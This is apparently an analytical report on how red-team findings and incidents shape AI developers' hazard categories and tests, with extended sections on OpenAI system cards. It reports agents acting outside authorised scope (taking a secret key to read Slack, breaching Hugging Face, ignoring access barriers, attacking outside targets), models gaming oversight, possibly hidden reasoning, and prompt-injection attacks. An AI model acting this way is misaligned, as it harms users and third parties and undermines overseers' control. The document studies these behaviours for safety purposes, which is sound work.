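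**Mapping old codes to new ones** is simple when categories merge but hard when they split. Each class in the seven-class classifier can be expanded back into a group of AILuminate hazards, a conversion its developers call "lossy but consistent". The class shows which group a text belongs to, but not which hazard within it. Likewise, an old "Privacy" code doesn't show whether an attempt involved monitoring. Someone has to reread the transcript to find out, so the team should keep transcripts for as long as its privacy rules allow.

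Coders then practise on borderline cases, and the team measures their agreement again. Classifiers need new training data, because one trained on the old labels will keep labelling some monitoring requests "Privacy". The 60 attempts are a small training set, and they came from only 22 people. The team should put all of each person's attempts in either the training data or the test data, because otherwise a classifier may score higher on the test just by recognising a person's phrasing.

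The new category also needs tests. Ahmad and colleagues describe using red teamers' prompts as seeds for larger automated evaluations. For a monitoring category, the seeds should include direct requests, requests framed as stories, and the vaguer wording of real users. They should also include harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, such as a couple asking how to share their locations, because otherwise an assistant could get a perfect score by refusing everything about phones.

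The vaguer requests need a scoring rule. According to Ghosh and colleagues, AILuminate's guidance favours assuming benign intent when content is truly ambiguous, and annotators are asked to flag borderline cases for review. Under that guidance, an ordinary explanation of location sharing would probably pass even if the user was a jealous husband who hadn't said he wanted to track his wife. That seems right for a single answer, but the test then can't measure this kind of misuse well.

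Writing test prompts early can expose a bad definition before anyone has recoded 520 attempts. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), which describes AILuminate's predecessor, reports that its developers worked on the taxonomy for ten weeks and refined the definitions by writing and reviewing prompts. They expected to update the taxonomy often.

### How public taxonomies admit new hazards

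A developer can change its own codebook quickly, but changing a shared taxonomy needs agreement from more people. For AILuminate, a working group chose the hazards by consensus. Anyone could join, but most members were researchers and engineers. Ghosh and colleagues call the taxonomy extendable and list new categories for emerging risks among future improvements. Consensus makes competing companies more likely to accept a category, but it probably also slows additions.

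NVIDIA's researchers took a more direct route with Aegis 2.0 by turning annotators' explanations of "Other" into new categories. The researchers decided which explanations were important or common enough to influence the list.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of AI risks, relies on published documents. It links each risk to its source, with quotations and page numbers, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* Members of the public can suggest missing frameworks, and a core research team reviews the suggestions on a rolling basis. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024) describes this process and lists adding or removing categories as a "stretch goal" for 2025. MIT added nine more frameworks in December 2025, according to McCarron's *New Updates to the MIT AI Risk Repository*.

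Outsiders can check the sources in MIT's repository more easily than a company's private transcripts. But a red team that discovers a hazard has to publish it, or persuade someone else to, before the repository can include it. The repository is therefore useful for checking whether others have already described a hazard, but it is unlikely to include one that emerged last month.

### Who decides, and who can check

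The people in a company who decide may have reasons to avoid a new category, since it creates work and can make a product look worse just before launch. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or closely related work. Many described testing that began only after the software was built, when changes were expensive.

One participant's team attacked a weather-prediction system and produced false disaster warnings. Managers first thought the warnings might be useful for promotion on social media. They ordered the team to stop after the attacks exposed a design flaw that the defenders couldn't fix. In such a company, an analyst who proposed a category for false emergency warnings would be asking managers to keep a permanent record of a problem they didn't want to hear about.

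Teams that work from a fixed list of terms may never propose a new category. At a social media company, four people each monitored a set of keywords, and one said they discussed only the assigned words. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. Neither procedure would reveal a harm that people can describe without the listed terms. Another participant, at an online retailer, said the company wanted only to avoid being the least compliant on safety.

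The interviewees were mostly young, more than half had under a year's experience of red teaming, and five were university researchers. The study can't show how common these pressures are, in China or elsewhere, but it does make a good case for separating the category decision from the launch decision. One sensible arrangement is for an analyst, the person responsible for the safeguard and an outside specialist to decide on the category together, with a deadline and a written record of any dissent. The product manager can comment but shouldn't have a veto.

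Outsiders have little information about this. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies' frameworks on whether they commit to open-ended red teaming that looks for unknown risks. For third-party red teaming, Amazon scored 10%, which means that its framework barely mentions the practice, and the other eleven scored 0%. For internal red teaming, Amazon, NVIDIA and the Abu Dhabi company G42 scored 10%, and the rest scored 0%.

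These scores measure published commitments, and a company may do more than it promises. Anthropic scored 0% although it had described open-ended red teaming in 2022, because the assessors counted only what was in its May 2025 framework, which Anthropic has since rewritten. OpenAI's case is more troubling because the company promised a "dedicated workstream for identifying and adding new or nascent categories of risk" in an early version of its framework, but not in the version that Stelling and colleagues assessed.

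Meta did better on handling newly discovered risks, scoring 75% for its process for adding them to its assessments once a model is in use. But the process starts only when a model can carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end, so it could miss a danger that is still developing.

Companies also don't always explain why they revise their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened some commitments between versions without a clear justification, while Anthropic published extensive reasons for its February 2026 rewrite. Changes to a hazard taxonomy need the same kind of explanation. If a company merges "Covert monitoring" back into "Privacy" without explanation, outsiders can't tell whether coders found the boundary unworkable or the results were embarrassing. A public change log with the old and new definitions, the reasons and the recalculated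 totals would help them judge, and it needn't reveal dangerous transcripts.

Regulation is starting to require some of this, at least for the gravest risks. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They are also expected to look for other risks that could be systemic, meaning they could cause large-scale harm. Signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator can check whether they have a process for this. A single case of covert monitoring would be too small to count, but a model that made such monitoring easy for millions of people might.

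California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own commitments. This encourages companies to keep their commitments but also to make fewer, because a company that never committed to looking for new hazards can't violate that commitment. Ahmad and colleagues, writing about OpenAI's own programme, conclude that red teaming needs external thresholds and ways to hold developers accountable for the risks it finds.

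## Red-team findings that changed developers' rules and tests

OpenAI has published several cases in which a red-team finding led to a new safeguard or test, but cases that led to a new hazard category are much harder to find. A link between a finding and a change counts as documented if the developer says that the finding led to the change, as likely if the subject and dates fit but the developer names no cause, and as conjecture if only the subject fits.

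### Early cases at OpenAI

Ahmad and colleagues describe four findings and what OpenAI did about them:

| Model | What red teamers found | What OpenAI did | New hazard category? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | Visual synonyms got past the defences against sexually explicit images | Strengthened the defences before launch | No, the harm was already covered |
| GPT-4 | The model could encode text and decode it again | Studied the ability further | No, this is an ability, not a harm |
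| DALL-E 3 | Gaps in the handling of misleading, sexually explicit and self-harm images | Built automated tests for some of the gaps | None named |
| GPT-4o | The model sometimes imitated the user's voice | Added safeguards and tests | Partly |

They credit red teaming with each of the four changes, so the links are documented. But they were writing for OpenAI about the value of its own programme, and had good reason to pick examples where red teaming worked.

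A codebook would list the visual synonyms under tactics, although Ahmad and colleagues call them a "category". They were a new way to ask for pictures that DALL-E 2's defences were already meant to prevent, so OpenAI could strengthen those defences without changing its list of harms.

OpenAI turned red-team findings on DALL-E 3 into a test. DALL-E 3 makes pictures from requests written by a language model. OpenAI had GPT-4 generate more prompts based on the red teamers' own. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the language model refused each forbidden prompt or rewrote it enough to make it acceptable. This check happens before the picture is made, so it could miss a harmful picture that came from an innocent-looking request.

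The voice case comes closest to producing a new category. GPT-4o can listen and speak, and more than 100 outside red teamers tested versions of it between March and June 2024. In rare cases it answered in the user's own voice. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a published report on the model's abilities, risks and tests, has a section on "unauthorized voice generation" that describes the risk, the safeguards and the test results.

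OpenAI trained GPT-4o on answers in preset voices. It also added a classifier that checks the audio as the model produces it and blocks the output if the voice doesn't match. In an internal test, the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the preset voice. About 4% of its alarms in English and 5% in other languages were false. OpenAI acknowledges that the classifier may cut off some non-English conversations unnecessarily.

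OpenAI describes the risks of fraud and false information from copied voices as very similar to those it had already identified with Voice Engine, its speech generator. The red team in effect widened this category by adding a case with no attacker, in which someone having an ordinary conversation suddenly hears their own voice.

Other links between red-team findings and tests in the same card are likely but unconfirmed, because OpenAI states that red-team data motivated several of its tests without matching each test to a finding. One test measures whether GPT-4o refuses to identify a speaker by voice. An early version refused 83% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 98% for the released version. The red teamers had covered "person identification", so they may well have prompted this test, but a privacy lawyer could also have suggested it.

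OpenAI also decided to block erotic and violent speech because it may be more evocative than the same words in writing. OpenAI attributes this policy change to the new medium, not to a red-team finding.

The lasting effect of the GPT-4 finding is the least certain. Red teamers saw that the model could use variants of Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits that most people can't read at a glance. OpenAI then studied whether one model could encrypt or compress a text so that another model could recover it.

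Three years later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) considers whether a model can hide its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and reports no evidence of this. The earlier use of Base64 on GPT-4 also involved messages that a human reader would miss, but a link between the two is conjecture. OpenAI now monitors its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, so it would have reason to worry about hidden reasoning even without the Base64 finding.

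### What lasts into later tests

Developers can reuse a red-team finding as a test without creating a new hazard category for it. Gray Swan, a company that develops red-teaming tools, tested GPT-6 Astra on 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 competitions. Each attack plants instructions in material that an agent will read. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra, compared with 27.0% against OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reruns jailbreaks from past rounds of testing to check that they still fail.

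Tests become less useful as models improve. OpenAI retired two sets of prompt-injection tests because recent models' scores were too high to tell the models apart. Its standard tests of harmful requests had the same problem, so it introduced a harder set that represents difficult conversations with real users. A test category can therefore keep its name while its examples come from a different source.

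OpenAI also renamed a category in the GPT-6 Astra card, changing "undermining evaluation validity" to "oversight gaming". The term applies when a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it, then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. OpenAI explains that the new name describes the mechanism more specifically. Without that explanation, a reader who searched for the old label could conclude that OpenAI had dropped the category.

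OpenAI also increased the number of kinds of misaligned behaviour it tracks from six to 11 "to be more comprehensive", but didn't attribute the change to a particular finding. To compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, it had both models continue the same 54,218 coding tasks and used the same monitor to label the results. This serves the same purpose as back-coding, because the longer list can't by itself make one model look worse.

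### NVIDIA, Meta and Anthropic

NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 is a clearer case of new categories. NVIDIA's researchers documented how annotators' explanations of "Other" became nine new categories, though red teamers deserve at most part of the credit. Anthropic's red-team attacks could not have added a category to Llama Guard, because Meta had fixed the list of categories in advance.

Anthropic's changes to the safeguards for its computer-using version of Claude are also documented, but Anthropic based them on users' conversations, not on red-team findings.

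Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve companies' frameworks low scores for identifying risks in general, as well as for open-ended red teaming. The median score for identifying risks was 16%, and a company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would still score only 47%. But a company with a low score could still be adding categories to its everyday content rules, which these frameworks don't cover.

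### Acting outside the authorised scope

An agent acts outside its authorised scope when it does something that its task doesn't permit. OpenAI gives the example of a simulation in which a user asked GPT-6 Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. The agent took a secret key from the settings of a running service and used it to read Slack messages. The user had not clearly permitted it to take the key.

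The subject became prominent after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test. Nobody was trying to make the agents misbehave, so this was an incident, not a red-team finding. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claimed that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". The matching section of the system card has the heading "Obeying Restrictions" and describes the first three of these tests:

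| Test | What the agent should do | GPT-5.6 Sol failed | GPT-6 Astra failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-review | Accept a second model's decision to block a command | 5% | 0% |
| Warnings | Respect a barrier such as an "access denied" message | 64% | 19% |
| Honeypot | Leave alone an unrelated service that contains the answer | 55.4% | 0% |
| Message board | Ignore improper instructions left for agents | 52% | 0% |

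OpenAI developed the honeypot test after the incident, using the hardest problems from ExploitGym, the benchmark involved in the attack. It planted a second copy of the answer in nearby infrastructure that the agent had no permission to attack. OpenAI cautions that the result covers only two planted services, so a score of zero doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra would respect every boundary.

The message-board test is in a separate section, "Unintended Agent-to-agent Communication", which OpenAI also traces to the incident. This section is the best candidate for a new category because it separates coordination between agents from hacking. OpenAI now measures how often agents look for each other, although it is still developing these tests. On problems like those in the attack, 43% of sampled GPT-5.6 Sol trajectories contained speculation about other agents, compared with under 4% for GPT-6 Astra.

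The UK government's AI Security Institute built another test for the same card after models had attacked real open-source projects. The test placed GPT-6 Astra in a simulated security exercise where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Researchers watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people use. GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it.

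Because the two results differ, anyone defining the category would need to give coders a rule for what an agent may do when its instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI attributes much of the misbehaviour in coding tasks to agents assuming they may do anything that nobody has clearly forbidden.

The results also depend heavily on the test. OpenAI lists "circumventing restrictions" as one of seven bad outcomes in simulated office work, and GPT-5.6 Sol did it in only 0.4% of cases there, compared with 64% in the test of warnings. OpenAI lists unauthorised transactions separately in the office results, at 38.0%, although an agent that spends money without permission has plainly exceeded its scope. A single failure rate for the whole category would mean little until OpenAI decides which of these behaviours belong in it.

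By late September, OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (Digital Trends), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI calls the problem "scope authorization". The model had become better at finishing tasks, but it sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside services when this could be unsafe.

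OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, confirms that the company held the model back to meet its safety standards, so the link between the internal tests and this decision is documented. But a decision about one model doesn't give coders a definition they could apply to others.

The links to OpenAI's written policies are weaker. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks. The headline links the revision to the breach, while the article's summary links it to GPT-6 Astra's growing ability to carry out cyberattacks. Either or both may have prompted the revision.

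In October OpenAI also updated its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to the summary of the change log in Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the new version has clearer guidance on authorisation and makes controlling and communicating side effects a "user-level" principle, which broadly means that users can adjust it. This seems sensible, since the user often decides what an agent may do.

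In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it updated the spec because models are taking more consequential actions and need good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. The update came a month after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so it is probably linked to the test results, though the link is not documented.

The change may also be smaller than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice. He objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. A codebook entry with a clear case but no borderline case would have the same fault.

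By the end of October 2026, acting outside the authorised scope was therefore the subject of a group of tests and written guidance, and a reason to withhold a model. It was not yet a settled hazard category because OpenAI's wording kept changing and its tests divided the behaviour in different ways. The main documented cause was the July incident, which may in turn have shaped later red teaming. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their security boundaries and contact agents they are meant to be isolated from, and all three goals match what happened in the incident.

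### Emotional reliance

Red teaming probably contributed less to the rules and tests for emotional reliance, in which a user comes to depend on a chatbot as they might on a friend or partner. One of OpenAI's two tests of GPT-6 Astra for such reliance is for users under 18 and includes difficult examples from real use. It reflects rules against romantic role play with teenagers and against a model presenting itself as a substitute for real relationships.

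The other test simulates long conversations with a difficult user, because some problems emerge only after many exchanges. OpenAI's standard tests score only the final reply, but this one scores every reply. Scoring only the final reply could miss, for example, a model that encourages dependence for twenty turns and then sensibly advises the user to call a friend.

OpenAI documents its use of real conversations in the test for teenagers, but it is less clear where the category came from. The Reddit posts about lost AI companions that Rowe and colleagues collected first peaked in August 2025. Such complaints came before the GPT-6 Astra tests and concern the same harm, so they probably influenced the category.

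Red teamers could also have contributed. OpenAI reports that the topics they covered for GPT-4o in 2024 included "emotional perception and anthropomorphism risks" (anthropomorphism means treating a machine as if it were a person). Some testers were therefore considering a related danger more than a year before that peak. But the list of topics doesn't show what they found, and any link between their work and the later tests is conjecture.

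### What developers leave out

The four cases that Ahmad and colleagues describe all led to some action. They don't reveal how many other groups of findings OpenAI considered, so their account can't show how often a finding leads to a change. In the DALL-E 3 case, OpenAI built automated tests only for "selected subdomains", which suggests that it left others out. Outsiders can't tell whether the problems in those others were too rare, too hard to score or not harmful enough.

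A documented link also doesn't show that the change depended on the red team. OpenAI's own staff also tested GPT-4o and might have noticed the imitated voices soon afterwards. The case for outside red teamers is stronger when a finding required knowledge or experience that the developer's staff lacked, but short published accounts rarely give enough detail to judge this.

According to LBCI's *أوبن إيه آي تتعهد بكشف انحرافات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, OpenAI has since adopted a framework for publicly disclosing unexpected or worrying behaviour by its models, even before it has found the cause or a complete fix. It released six cases from training and evaluation in which models acted without permission, hid mistakes or used online services in unauthorised ways. OpenAI cautioned that these cases don't necessarily show how common such behaviour is.

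Disclosures like these should make it easier to trace a later rule or test back to a failure. They are less likely to include the groups of attempts that analysts considered and rejected as categories, which would be better evidence of how a developer chooses its categories.
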